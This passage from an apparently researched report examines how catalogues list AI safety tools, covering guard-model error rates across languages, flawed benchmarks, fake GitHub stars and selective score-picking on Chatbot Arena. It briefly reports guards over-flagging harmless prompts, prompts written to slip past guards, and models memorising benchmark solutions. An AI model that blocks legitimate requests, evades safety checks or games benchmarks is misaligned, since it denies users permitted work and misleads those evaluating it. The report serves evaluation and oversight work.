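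The distributed databases are mostly fast enough for a catalogue, but not yet accurate enough. A catalogue should take its first warning from the malware list and keep reading the other records as they arrive. If the records list different affected versions, an editor should check the maintainers' advisory before marking a release as safe or dangerous. An editor would have needed only a few minutes to see that the PyPI range was wrong.

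### Flaws that get no advisory

The CVE programme's rules define a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness that somebody can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The XML flaw in Guardrails AI easily fits this definition. A guard model that fails to recognise a new kind of threat usually doesn't, because the software is running as its makers built it. A benchmark with wrong answers doesn't either, even if developers rely on its scores to decide whether a model is safe to release.

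A failure of detection can sometimes get a CVE number. Picklescan, a tool that looks for dangerous instructions in pickle files, once left Python's package installer off its list of dangerous functions. A malicious model could use the installer to fetch harmful code and still pass the scan. The flaw received the number CVE-2025-1716, and the developers fixed it in version 0.0.21. It suited the CVE format because the scanner follows explicit rules, and adding the missing rule solved the problem for everyone who upgraded.

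A guard model's failure rarely fits a record that lists affected versions and a repaired one. Suppose researchers find that a guard approves 40 per cent of threats written in a new slang. Every version is affected, and other guards trained on the same data may be too. Retraining may reduce the figure to 10 per cent but make the guard worse at something else, so there is no clear repaired version to record. The severity also depends on the application, since the failure could be trivial in a tool for summarising invoices but serious in a chat service for children.

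A catalogue that imports advisories could accurately print "no known vulnerabilities" beside such a guard, but many readers would take that to mean the guard works. A more careful label is "no published advisories for version 2.1 as of 5 December", with a separate field for published detection failures.

### Databases of AI failures

Several databases do cover AI failures that are not security vulnerabilities, though they differ in what they count as an entry.

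The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems in use. The OECD runs a similar monitor that uses software to find incidents in news stories. Both record events. An entry about a chatbot that gave somebody dangerous advice may identify the company that ran it, but seldom the guard model, if any, that had checked the reply. Both databases are about as current as the news, but news outlets are unlikely to report a guard model's blind spot until it has harmed somebody.

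The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a volunteer project, is closer to what a catalogue needs. It accepts reports about particular models, datasets and systems, with evidence of how each one failed, and it covers ethical and performance problems as well as security. But toolmakers don't have to report to it, so a missing entry is very weak evidence that a guard has no serious weakness. MITRE's ATLAS, also public, mainly describes techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. It can help a developer decide what to test, but it doesn't list faulty tools.

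It is hard to measure how current these databases are because some flaws have no clear start date. The delay for Guardrails AI 0.10.1 is easy to calculate because the upload time was recorded, but a guard's blind spot to new slang may have begun when the guard was trained, when people began using the slang, or when a researcher first tested it. A catalogue can at least show when somebody last tested the guard and on what kind of messages.

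In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues propose a more organised system, with a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for outside researchers who report in good faith, and a shared way to send each report to every developer it may concern. Sharing reports matters because the same prompt often defeats models from several companies. A CVE record starts from a product and lists its affected versions, but a report on a guard would have to start from a kind of message and list every guard that misses it.

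## Does a listed guard model or evaluation do what it claims?

To find out which guard models miss a certain kind of message, someone has to run them on examples of it and compare their verdicts with the right answers. The usual checks on a package (signatures, recent commits and advisories) don't involve this test, so a guard that approved every message could pass all three.

Automated tests in the project's repository don't show whether a guard model or evaluation does what it claims. A guard's tests usually confirm that the model loads and returns a label in the right format. Whether the label is right depends on what people count as harmful, whereas a sorting function has one correct output for each input, which its developers can test for. An evaluation harness can add up its scores correctly and still give a high mark to a model that has memorised the questions.

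### What the World Privacy Forum found in 2023

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), from the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, was an early attempt to examine the validity of listed tools. It covered 18 AI governance tools from governments and international bodies. Most were guidance documents, questionnaires or scoring schemes, and a few included software. Seven of the 18 (38.9 per cent, usually reported as 38) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers had criticised: the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME.

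The four-fifths rule comes from US hiring guidelines of 1978. If an employer hires 50 per cent of male applicants but only 35 per cent of female applicants, the ratio is 70 per cent, and the rule treats anything under 80 per cent as evidence of adverse impact. Toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 turned this threshold into code that people apply to other decisions in other countries. Andrews reports in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that US employment officials have warned against relying on the rule alone even for hiring. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, typically for one decision at a time, and can mislead people who use them to explain a complex model as a whole.

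Kaye and Dixon judged the tools from their documentation and the scholarly literature, and counted any tool whose documents mentioned a disputed method such as SHAP or LIME. Singapore's AI Verify software includes a SHAP plug-in, but Chile's standard contract terms only suggest LIME as one possible method. The Monetary Authority of Singapore was also counted, although one of its documents warned that such techniques could themselves introduce bias. Kaye told Hendrix (2024), in an interview for *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, that 38 per cent of the tools included "faulty AI fixes". The count shows only that 38 per cent mentioned a disputed method in their documents.

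The OECD's catalogue was one of the seven, and 15 of its entries used or referred to the disputed methods. François and colleagues based their warning about the catalogue on this review. Karine Perset of the OECD told Andrews that her organisation agreed with the concerns, could not vet every tool, and was working on a way for outsiders to report problems.

The review dealt mainly with fairness and explainability, and its research ended in October 2023, before Meta released the first Llama Guard. Its approach would also be of limited use for guard models, because their errors appear only when somebody runs them, whereas an expert can tell that a fairness formula is wrong for the purpose by reading it.

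### What does a 90 per cent detection rate mean in use?

A guard's detection rate is the share of harmful messages it catches. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. Suppose a guard with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 2 per cent false-alarm rate screens 100,000 prompts sent to a chat service, of which 1 per cent are harmful.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
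| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |

Nearly seven in ten flags are wrong, because harmless prompts are so much more common than harmful ones. A moderator who reads the flagged prompts will spend most of their time on harmless ones. If the service blocks flagged prompts automatically, it will refuse 1,980 legitimate requests. This problem isn't apparent from the guard's overall accuracy of 97.9 per cent, and a guard that approved every prompt would score 99 per cent.

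Better detection would hardly help the moderator. Even if the guard caught all 1,000 harmful prompts, two thirds of its flags would be wrong. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.3 per cent would reduce the false flags to 297, and three quarters of all flags would be right. But makers don't always publish this rate. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compares six published defences against prompt injection, and only three come with a usable false-alarm rate.

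Papers on guards usually combine both kinds of error in an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100:

F1 = 100 × (2 × correct flags) ÷ (2 × correct flags + false flags + missed messages)

In the example, the F1 score is 100 × 1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 1,980 + 100), or about 46. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the same guard would score about 94. So an F1 score from a test set is little help in predicting how well a guard will work in a product unless the developer knows how common harmful messages are in both.

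### How do open guards perform on other people's data?

Guard makers usually choose the test sets for the scores they report. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a guard vendor, compared 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. To test how well guards screen users' requests, they used 300 harmless prompts and 1,100 harmful ones, 100 in each of 11 categories. For most categories they wrote 30 prompts themselves, took 40 from published datasets, and generated 30 with a language model. They ran the guards on the whole set five times and averaged the results.

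In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 guards for Singapore's government technology agency. They collected 1,341 messages in Singlish, the local variety of English, and translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

The table shows four open guards that appear in both studies: Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, WildGuard from the research institute Ai2, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Meta's Llama Guard 4. The two percentages come from Waibl and colleagues and the F1 scores from Chua and colleagues.

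| Guard | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 in Singlish | F1 in Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | 79 | 83 |
| WildGuard-7B | 92.5% | 0.3% | 79 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 82 | 77 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% | 61 | 74 |

The low false-alarm rates apply only to plainly innocent requests, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases. The sample was also small. A guard that flags none of 300 harmless prompts could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to 1.3 per cent, or about 1,290 false flags in the example above.

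False-alarm rates are very different on harder prompts. *Exstill* (2026), a paper by the makers of a competing guard, tests guards on harmless prompts that merely sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Gpt-oss-safeguard and two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged between 17.8 and 29.2 per cent of these prompts. Llama Guard 4, which has the worst false-alarm rate in the table, flagged only 6.8 per cent.

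A guard's detection rate also depends heavily on the prompts used to test it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0 per cent on the published prompts to 33.8 per cent on the new ones. The margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points, far too small to explain the drop. Almost all the new prompts were harmful, so 33.8 per cent is close to the share of harmful prompts the guard detected. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points.

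Young suspects that some guards were trained on the published prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, since Young designed many of them to get past guards, and a determined person can sometimes evade any of these models. Waibl and colleagues' results suggest that difficulty explains much of the drop. Most of their prompts were also new, but they were openly harmful, and Qwen3Guard-8B caught nearly all of them.

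Even independent findings can go out of date quickly. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) concluded that asking a general-purpose model whether a request was harmful worked much better than using the specialised guards on the market. A year later, using a newer version of the same benchmark, Waibl and colleagues found that the best systems of each kind did not differ significantly in detection on ordinary requests, and that the specialised guards were typically about five times faster.

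### Other languages and other definitions of harm

WildGuard's makers reported an average F1 of 86 on English test sets, but Chua and colleagues measured an average of 47 across the four languages they tested. In Tamil, WildGuard scored 2, which means it caught only about 1 per cent of the unsafe messages. Poor translation can't be the main reason, because Qwen3Guard scored 83 on the same Tamil text.

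About a fifth of the Singlish messages came from a process that looked for mistakes by five existing guards, including Llama Guard 3, so the test is probably harder on those five than on others. The F1 scores are also a poor measure of false alarms, because 77 per cent of the messages were unsafe. A guard that flagged every message would have had an F1 of about 87, higher than the best average in the study, which was 82. False alarms can be a serious problem in local speech. For example, most guards treated "Jump down MRT track", a common Singlish expression of frustration, as a sign of suicidal intent.

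False alarms are also a problem in Polish. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a paper by the makers of a Polish guard, reports that competing multilingual guards wrongly flagged about one in six Polish prompts. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that when the same request reached a guard in another language, open models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much, while the guards that blocked too little all had fewer than 10 billion. An English-only test would miss these problems.

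A low score can also mean that the guard and the test define harm differently. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), Google's ShieldGemma-27B flagged no more than 6 per cent of misinformation prompts in any of eight languages. But Google's stated policies for ShieldGemma cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, not misinformation. A smaller version caught only 18.3 per cent of the harmful prompts in Waibl and colleagues' test, whose categories include plagiarism and invasion of privacy. These results could rule out ShieldGemma for a news site that needs to catch misinformation, but not for a dating app that mainly needs to catch harassment.

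The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a third label, "Controversial", which Alibaba gave Qwen3Guard for messages that are harmful under some reasonable policies but not others. Developers can treat these messages as harmful (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). In Waibl and colleagues' test, switching from strict to loose mode lowered Qwen3Guard-8B's detection rate from 94.9 to 82.3 per cent.

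Which mode scores higher depends on the test. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a paper from another guard maker, reports that Qwen3Guard-8B has an F1 of 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode on the Aegis dataset. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it scores 69 in strict mode and 81 in loose mode. A vendor who picked the better mode for each test could advertise scores of 91 and 81, though no single mode achieves both.

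### When the test is wrong

Some apparent errors by a guard model are errors in the benchmark's labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) reviews a sample of its guard's mistakes on five benchmarks and attributes a substantial share of them to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels. The guard's developers had an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because messages can be hard to sort into "harmful" and "harmless".

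The same model can also get different scores on the same test, because harnesses differ in how they present questions and score answers. The difference is sometimes small. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists F1 scores of 85.9 and 87.1 for one guard under two scoring protocols. Changing the instructions can matter much more. Waibl and colleagues tested general-purpose models as guards with three sets of instructions. With the shortest, GPT-5.2 classified 93.9 per cent of prompts correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 74.5 per cent. With a longer set, the same models scored 86.1 and 84.5 per cent on the same prompts, which reduced the gap from 19 points to less than 2.

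Test data can favour one company's models too. In Waibl and colleagues' first run, a small Mistral model scored about 97 per cent, far ahead of the other systems. They became suspicious because another Mistral model had generated some of the prompts. When they used a different model to rephrase those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94 per cent, while the other systems' scores hardly changed.

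Evaluations that use a language model as judge, as TrustEval does, are also vulnerable to the judge's mistakes. Chua and colleagues let three models vote on the label for each message, after checking them against six human experts on 50 examples. The models' agreement with the experts was respectable, between 0.68 and 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Judges can also be inconsistent between languages. Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* reports that model-based guards scored English and Farsi answers differently under identical policies.

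A judge's false alarms matter most when the failures it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The reported rate of harmful answers will be 6.7 per cent. If the developer then halves the true rate to 1 per cent, the reported rate will fall only to about 5.9 per cent, and the developer may well conclude that the work achieved little.

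### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified measures programming ability with 500 problems from real Python projects, and automated tests check whether a model's solutions work. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after human reviewers had checked the problems. Companies soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a new model. It also mattered for safety because OpenAI tracks models' ability to program on their own under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

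On 23 February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so OpenAI audited the 27.6 per cent of problems that models often failed to find out whether they were too hard or broken. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems and solutions in training.

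These percentages correspond to about 138 audited problems, of which about 82, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, were flawed. If the tests for those problems rejected all of a perfect programmer's solutions, that programmer would score about 84 per cent. A model that remembered the published solutions could score higher. So once the best models had passed 80 per cent, a further rise could reflect better programming or more memorised solutions.

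The flawed tests had been in the benchmark from the start, but they mattered less when models failed most problems for other reasons. They became a serious obstacle only as the models improved. The benchmark lost its value without anyone changing it, so a catalogue's maintainers would not have found the problem by monitoring the benchmark's commits, signatures and advisories.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of the research group's own results, is now labelled "Flawed". Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 problems, the ones it could validate on its own computers. In February 2026 it also made a major upgrade to its scaffold, the software through which a model works on each problem, so scores from before and after are hard to compare. Leaving out 16 problems can also change a score. A model that solves 400 of the 484 gets 82.6 per cent, but on the full test it would get between 80.0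 and 83.2 per cent, depending on how many of the other 16 it solved. That range is about half the progress OpenAI had seen in six months.

### How many prompts does it take to check a claim?

Suppose a maker claims that a guard catches 90 per cent of harmful prompts, but the true figure is 85 per cent. A tester with 20 prompts will probably not notice. By the usual standards, a test should have at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a true claim and an 80 per cent chance of exposing a false one. The number of harmful prompts it needs is then:

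n = [(1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)]² ≈ 315

The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance if the true rate is 90 or 85 per cent. The multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent standards. Out of 315 prompts, a guard with a true rate of 90 per cent will catch about 284 on average, and one with a true rate of 85 per cent about 268. The tester should doubt the claim if the guard catches 273 or fewer.

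Smaller differences take many more prompts. Distinguishing 87.5 per cent from 90 per cent takes about 1,200. Comparing two guards with true rates of 85 and 90 per cent takes about 685 prompts per guard if they receive different prompts, but usually fewer if they receive the same ones. The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. 315 rewordings of 20 requests contain much less information than 315 separate requests.

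By this standard, Waibl and colleagues' 1,100 harmful prompts are plenty for estimating an overall detection rate, but the 100 in each category are too few for fine comparisons. For example, if a guard catches 90 of the 100 self-harm prompts, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 94 per cent.

Ideally, testers would draw their prompts from real traffic. But if only 1 per cent of messages are harmful, somebody has to read about 31,500 to find 315 harmful ones. Most testers write or generate harmful prompts instead, which takes much less work, but those prompts may not resemble what users send.

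### Does it make sense to publish scores at all?

Critics of guard rankings argue that no single score suits every use, and the evidence strongly supports them. Waibl and colleagues chose not to combine detection, false alarms, speed and cost into one number, because the right balance depends on the product. In *Introducing any-guardrail*, which announces software for switching between guards, Mozilla.ai writes that one of the biggest complaints about guards is that they don't work in a company's own setting. Often the guard's categories of harm don't match the company's.

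Two guards with almost the same F1 score may not be interchangeable. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a guard maker's paper, compares the maker's own model with one from DeepSeek. Their F1 scores on harmful requests are 88.8 and 88.5. But when each model's cut-off for flagging messages is set so that it flags at most 5 per cent of safe requests, Iris Content Guard catches 78.6 per cent of harmful requests and DeepSeek's model catches 46.6 per cent. F1 is therefore a poor basis for choosing between them if a company can't tolerate many false alarms.

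Services also differ in which errors matter more to them. Suppose a second guard, given the 100,000 prompts in the example, catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of the harmless ones. The original guard catches 100 more harmful prompts but also wrongly flags 1,683 more harmless ones, or about 17 for each extra catch. A service whose moderators review every flag might accept that, but one that blocks flagged requests automatically might not.

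This is a reason to avoid a single score, but test results are still worth publishing. A developer who knows a guard's detection and false-alarm rates can do the same arithmetic with their own traffic and their own view of how much harm each kind of error does. Without published rates, they have to rely on the vendor's claims or the guard's popularity. Better safety evaluations were the top request in Spisak, Greco and colleagues' 2024 survey of members of the AI Alliance, an industry and research group. The survey received 110 responses, and respondents did not trust the existing benchmarks.

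A useful catalogue entry would therefore give the two rates separately, with the number of prompts used to measure each. It would also state the languages tested, the definition of harm, the guard's version and mode, the date of the test, and who ran it. Developers would still have to test the guard on their own messages, but they could rule out many candidates first. For example, if an entry for WildGuard-7B stated that it caught about 1 per cent of unsafe messages in Tamil, a developer with Tamil-speaking users could rule it out regardless of its scores in English.

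## How do popularity counts, vendors and funding distort what gets listed?

Catalogue editors rarely have test results like WildGuard's when they decide what to list. For open-source projects on GitHub, the OECD's automated search relies on popularity instead. It counts stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, and forks, which are copies users make to change the code.

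### How popular does a project have to be?

The FAQ for the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives two different thresholds for selecting projects by stars and forks. The first is the 99th percentile, and the second, further down, is the 90th percentile "for each AI principle". Out of 10,000 projects, about 100 would pass the first and about 1,000 the second. Both could be right if the OECD ranks all AI projects together in one case and, say, only fairness projects in the other, but the FAQ doesn't explain this. It also doesn't give a number of stars, so toolmakers can't tell how many they need.

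Even genuine counts favour tools with a wide audience. A guard model for Tamil will probably never have as many stars as a general toolkit for English chatbots, however well it works. A high count also doesn't guarantee maintenance, since the abandoned npm packages that Miller and colleagues found had about as many stars as the other packages.

### How researchers detect fake stars

Merchants also sell GitHub stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100, and some projects have offered gifts in return for them. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns that sellers find hard to avoid.

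Some sellers of GitHub stars create throwaway accounts. An account has the "low activity signature" if it has starred only one project and taken at most one other action, in the same project on the same day. A real person who tries GitHub once and gives up leaves the same pattern, so He and colleagues ignored projects with fewer than 50 suspicious stars.

Other sellers reuse their accounts. These accounts keep starring the same projects at around the same time, because the seller has promised each customer quick delivery. He and colleagues call this the "lockstep signature". Here is a small example with three accounts and three projects:

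| | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 3 March | 5 March | No star |
| Project Y | No star | 10 April | 12 April |
| Project Z | 1 June | No star | 20 June |

Each project received stars from two of the three accounts within 30 days. Three coworkers with similar interests could easily produce this pattern, so He and colleagues looked for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects. Each project had to receive stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

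The search flagged 6.0 million stars in 26,254 projects. Many of these projects had probably not bought stars, because fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept only projects where more than 10 per cent of all stars were fake and where, in at least one month, more than 50 fake stars made up over half of the new stars. This left 18,617 projects with suspected fake-star campaigns, which had 3.81 million of the flagged stars.

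To find out how much their method misses, He and colleagues tried it on a known network that used fake stars to spread malware. The method detected 688 of the network's 847 projects (81 per cent) and 76 per cent of its accounts. False alarms are harder to measure, because outsiders can't tell whether somebody paid for a star. As an indirect check, He and colleagues counted the projects and accounts that had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. About 90 per cent of the projects with fake-star campaigns were gone, compared with 5 per cent of a random sample. For accounts, the figures were 57 and 3.5 per cent.

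These checks are most convincing for malware, which GitHub tries to remove. A catalogue is more likely to list one of the 1,783 projects still on GitHub, and the evidence that any one of them bought stars is weaker. The researchers accept that some of their suspects may be innocent, and they avoid naming projects that aren't obviously malicious.

Of the nearly 600 survivors that He and colleagues classified, 23 per cent were spam or phishing and 17 per cent were AI projects, the second-largest group. Many of the AI projects were code for academic papers or products from start-ups. Among the 78 projects that had reached GitHub's Trending page, AI was the largest group, with 25. The study doesn't include a separate count of AI safety tools.

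### Do fake stars work?

Fake stars attract little real interest, and only briefly. In a study by He and colleagues, a project that gained 1 per cent more fake stars in a month tended to gain 0.07 per cent more real stars the next month and 0.03 per cent more the month after. After that, the association was negative. The association was about five times as strong for real stars, and it stayed positive. These are correlations, and a maintainer who buys stars may also neglect the project in ways that put people off.

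So buying stars to impress developers is probably a waste of money. Buying them to get into the OECD's catalogue might work better, because the automated search would count the fake stars. The stars would only have to last until the search ran, and the resulting entry could stay up for two years without an update. Counting forks as well gives little protection. About 7 per cent of the accounts in the campaigns did almost nothing but star and fork repositories, and He and colleagues believe that some merchants sell both. They did not compare their data with any catalogue, so it is unclear whether anyone has got a tool listed this way.

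He and colleagues advise against relying on stars alone for important decisions and suggest signs of real adoption as a better measure. About 70 per cent of the 738 published packages linked to suspected campaigns had no other packages depending on them. The researchers have also published their detection software, which the security company Socket uses to warn customers about suspicious dependencies. The OECD could run the same check before its search adds a project.

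### When a listing becomes an advertisement

Toolmakers can also submit their own tools to the OECD and then mention the OECD in their marketing. Holistic AI announced that the OECD had accepted five of its "approved tools", although the OECD states that it does not vet or endorse what it lists. Only one of the five is an open-source library, which measures and reduces bias. The others are a governance platform, two kinds of audit and a set of guides to reducing risk.

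One of the audits is for companies that must comply with New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Holistic AI describes this audit as "fully independent and impartial". A company looking for an auditor could easily take "approved" to mean that the OECD had checked the quality of the audits. The announcement ends with an email address and an invitation to book a demonstration.

This use of listings probably affects which tools get submitted. A company selling a tool has good reason to submit it and keep its entry up to date, while a university group with a better test set may have little to gain from doing so. The OECD partly corrects for this by searching for tools automatically and accepting submissions from third parties, but the search only helps tools that are already popular. The OECD could also ask companies to describe their tools as "listed" rather than "approved".

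### Who pays for ROOST?

ROOST's main funders include companies whose tools it lists. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) reports that ROOST launched with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others. François puts the figure at $28 million.

The funders have a practical reason to want good shared tools. In 2018, Twitter bought Smyte, a company that screened content for other online services, and cut off Smyte's customers half an hour after announcing the deal. Discord, one of those customers, had to build its own replacement. A company can't cut off users of an open-source tool this way, because those users can keep running their own copies.

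ROOST leaves each platform to write its own content rules, so funding it doesn't give a company a say in what other platforms allow. Its list shows no obvious favouritism. It includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard from Meta, which was not a partner at launch, according to Platformer. One of the list's caveats is about the Content Safety API from Google, a funder.

Funders may have more influence over which tools exist in the first place. ROOST started with software for finding and reporting child sexual abuse material, classifiers for other harmful content, and consoles for human moderators. Large platforms and the wider public both need these tools, and the Columbia Convening had found serious gaps in open tools for child safety. But a tool that no funder needs, such as a test for a language with few paying users, may never get built, and then a catalogue can't list it.

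ROOST's new research into tools that detect child sexual abuse material is a more delicate case, because Google funds ROOST and makes one of these tools. ROOST should mention the funding wherever it reports how Google's tool performed, though the funding doesn't make the results wrong.

### How companies picked their best scores on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating strong opponents.

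*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that some companies had privately tested several unreleased versions of a model, seen the scores, and then released the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories between January and March 2025. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which makes competing models. They disclose this and say that their own experience of submitting models led to the study.

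Choosing the best score from several versions of a model gives an advantage even if the versions are identical, because each score depends partly on luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from that noise. Each copy's margin of error was about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. If a company submitted 27 identical copies with that margin, the top score would be about 21 points too high on average.

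Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two estimates are compatible because the margin of error shrinks as votes accumulate. Singh and colleagues' simulation is harder to interpret. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which Singh and colleagues chose themselves.

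Arena also argued that private testing benefits users by helping companies find their best model. That is a fair point if the chosen version is better in general, but it may only be better at pleasing Arena's voters. In April 2025, Arena acknowledged that the Llama 4 version on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

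Some of the dispute comes from different definitions. Arena accused Singh and colleagues of putting the share of open models at 8.8 per cent, when its own figure was 40.9 per cent. But Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from models whose weights are public. They estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9 per cent of the data and models with public weights 29.7 per cent, a total of 38.6 per cent.

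Arena denied having a secret policy, pointing out that it had published its rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024. It said any company could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed. But it also promised to state explicitly that companies may test several versions, which suggests the published rules had been unclear.

### What Arena changed

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several changes after the study. In July 2025, Arena began giving more weight to contests between models that appear less often. In September, it started removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also began marking a score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the released model has enough new votes. This rule is stricter than Arena's original promise, which covered only companies that tested more than 10 versions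 at once.

New votes are a good way to correct for luck, because a version that scored well by chance will tend to drop. They don't help if the company has chosen a version that suits Arena's voters but is worse for other uses. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time. Arena has met another of their requests, for a public list of retired models.

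Guard makers can pick their best scores on public benchmarks in the same way. Catalogue editors who want to publish a maker's score could ask how many versions the maker tested, or have someone test the released version on new prompts.

Arena also earns money from the companies it ranks. Roof and Drew list OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. The Next Web (2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in $30 million a year by December 2025 and more than three times that by June 2026. Arena still calls its platform "free and independent" in *$100M in eight months*. None of this shows that customers get better scores, and Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data so that outsiders can check. But a company that depends on the firms it ranks has a reason not to upset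 them, and research on other paid checkers shows how much this incentive can matter.

### Did websites with trust seals deserve more trust?

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices for a fee. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) asked whether sites with the seal were safer than others.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software automatically visited websites, entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. The software also installed the programs a site offered and scanned them for spyware. The table gives results for about half a million popular sites, including those with a stricter seal from BBBOnLine.

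| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the most eager to apply. A dishonest site gains more from a seal than a shop that people already trust, and TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves. TRUSTe also had a financial reason to be lenient, because it earned up to $7,999 a year from each site it certified and nothing from those it rejected. Between January 2003 and Edelman's study, it received 3,416 complaints and did not require any site to change anything as a result.

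TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings when an early version of the paper came out. It said 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and every successful site had to make changes first. Its rules covered privacy, while SiteAdvisor's tests covered spam and spyware, so a site could follow the rules and still fail the tests. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a sign of general good conduct. Edelman also served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

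The evidence for BBBOnLine is weaker than the table suggests, because its result rests on only three bad sites and is not statistically significant. Its checks were also slow. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

A volunteer catalogue that charges nothing doesn't lose income when it rejects a tool, so it lacks TRUSTe's financial reason to be lenient. Adverse selection could still be a problem if the editors rely on what makers say about themselves, because the makers of a weak guard model can then get the same entry as everyone else, and they may want it more.

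Nobody seems to have tested whether listed AI safety tools are worse than unlisted ones, and there may be too few tools for a clear answer. At the rate for sites with TRUSTe's seal, about two of the 40 open-source tools in OWASP's landscape would be bad, compared with one at the rate for sites without the seal. A difference that small could easily be chance.

### What happened when auditors no longer depended on their clients?

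In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories choose and pay the auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news may not get hired again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups, one of which kept the existing system. For the other group, they made four changes:

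- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
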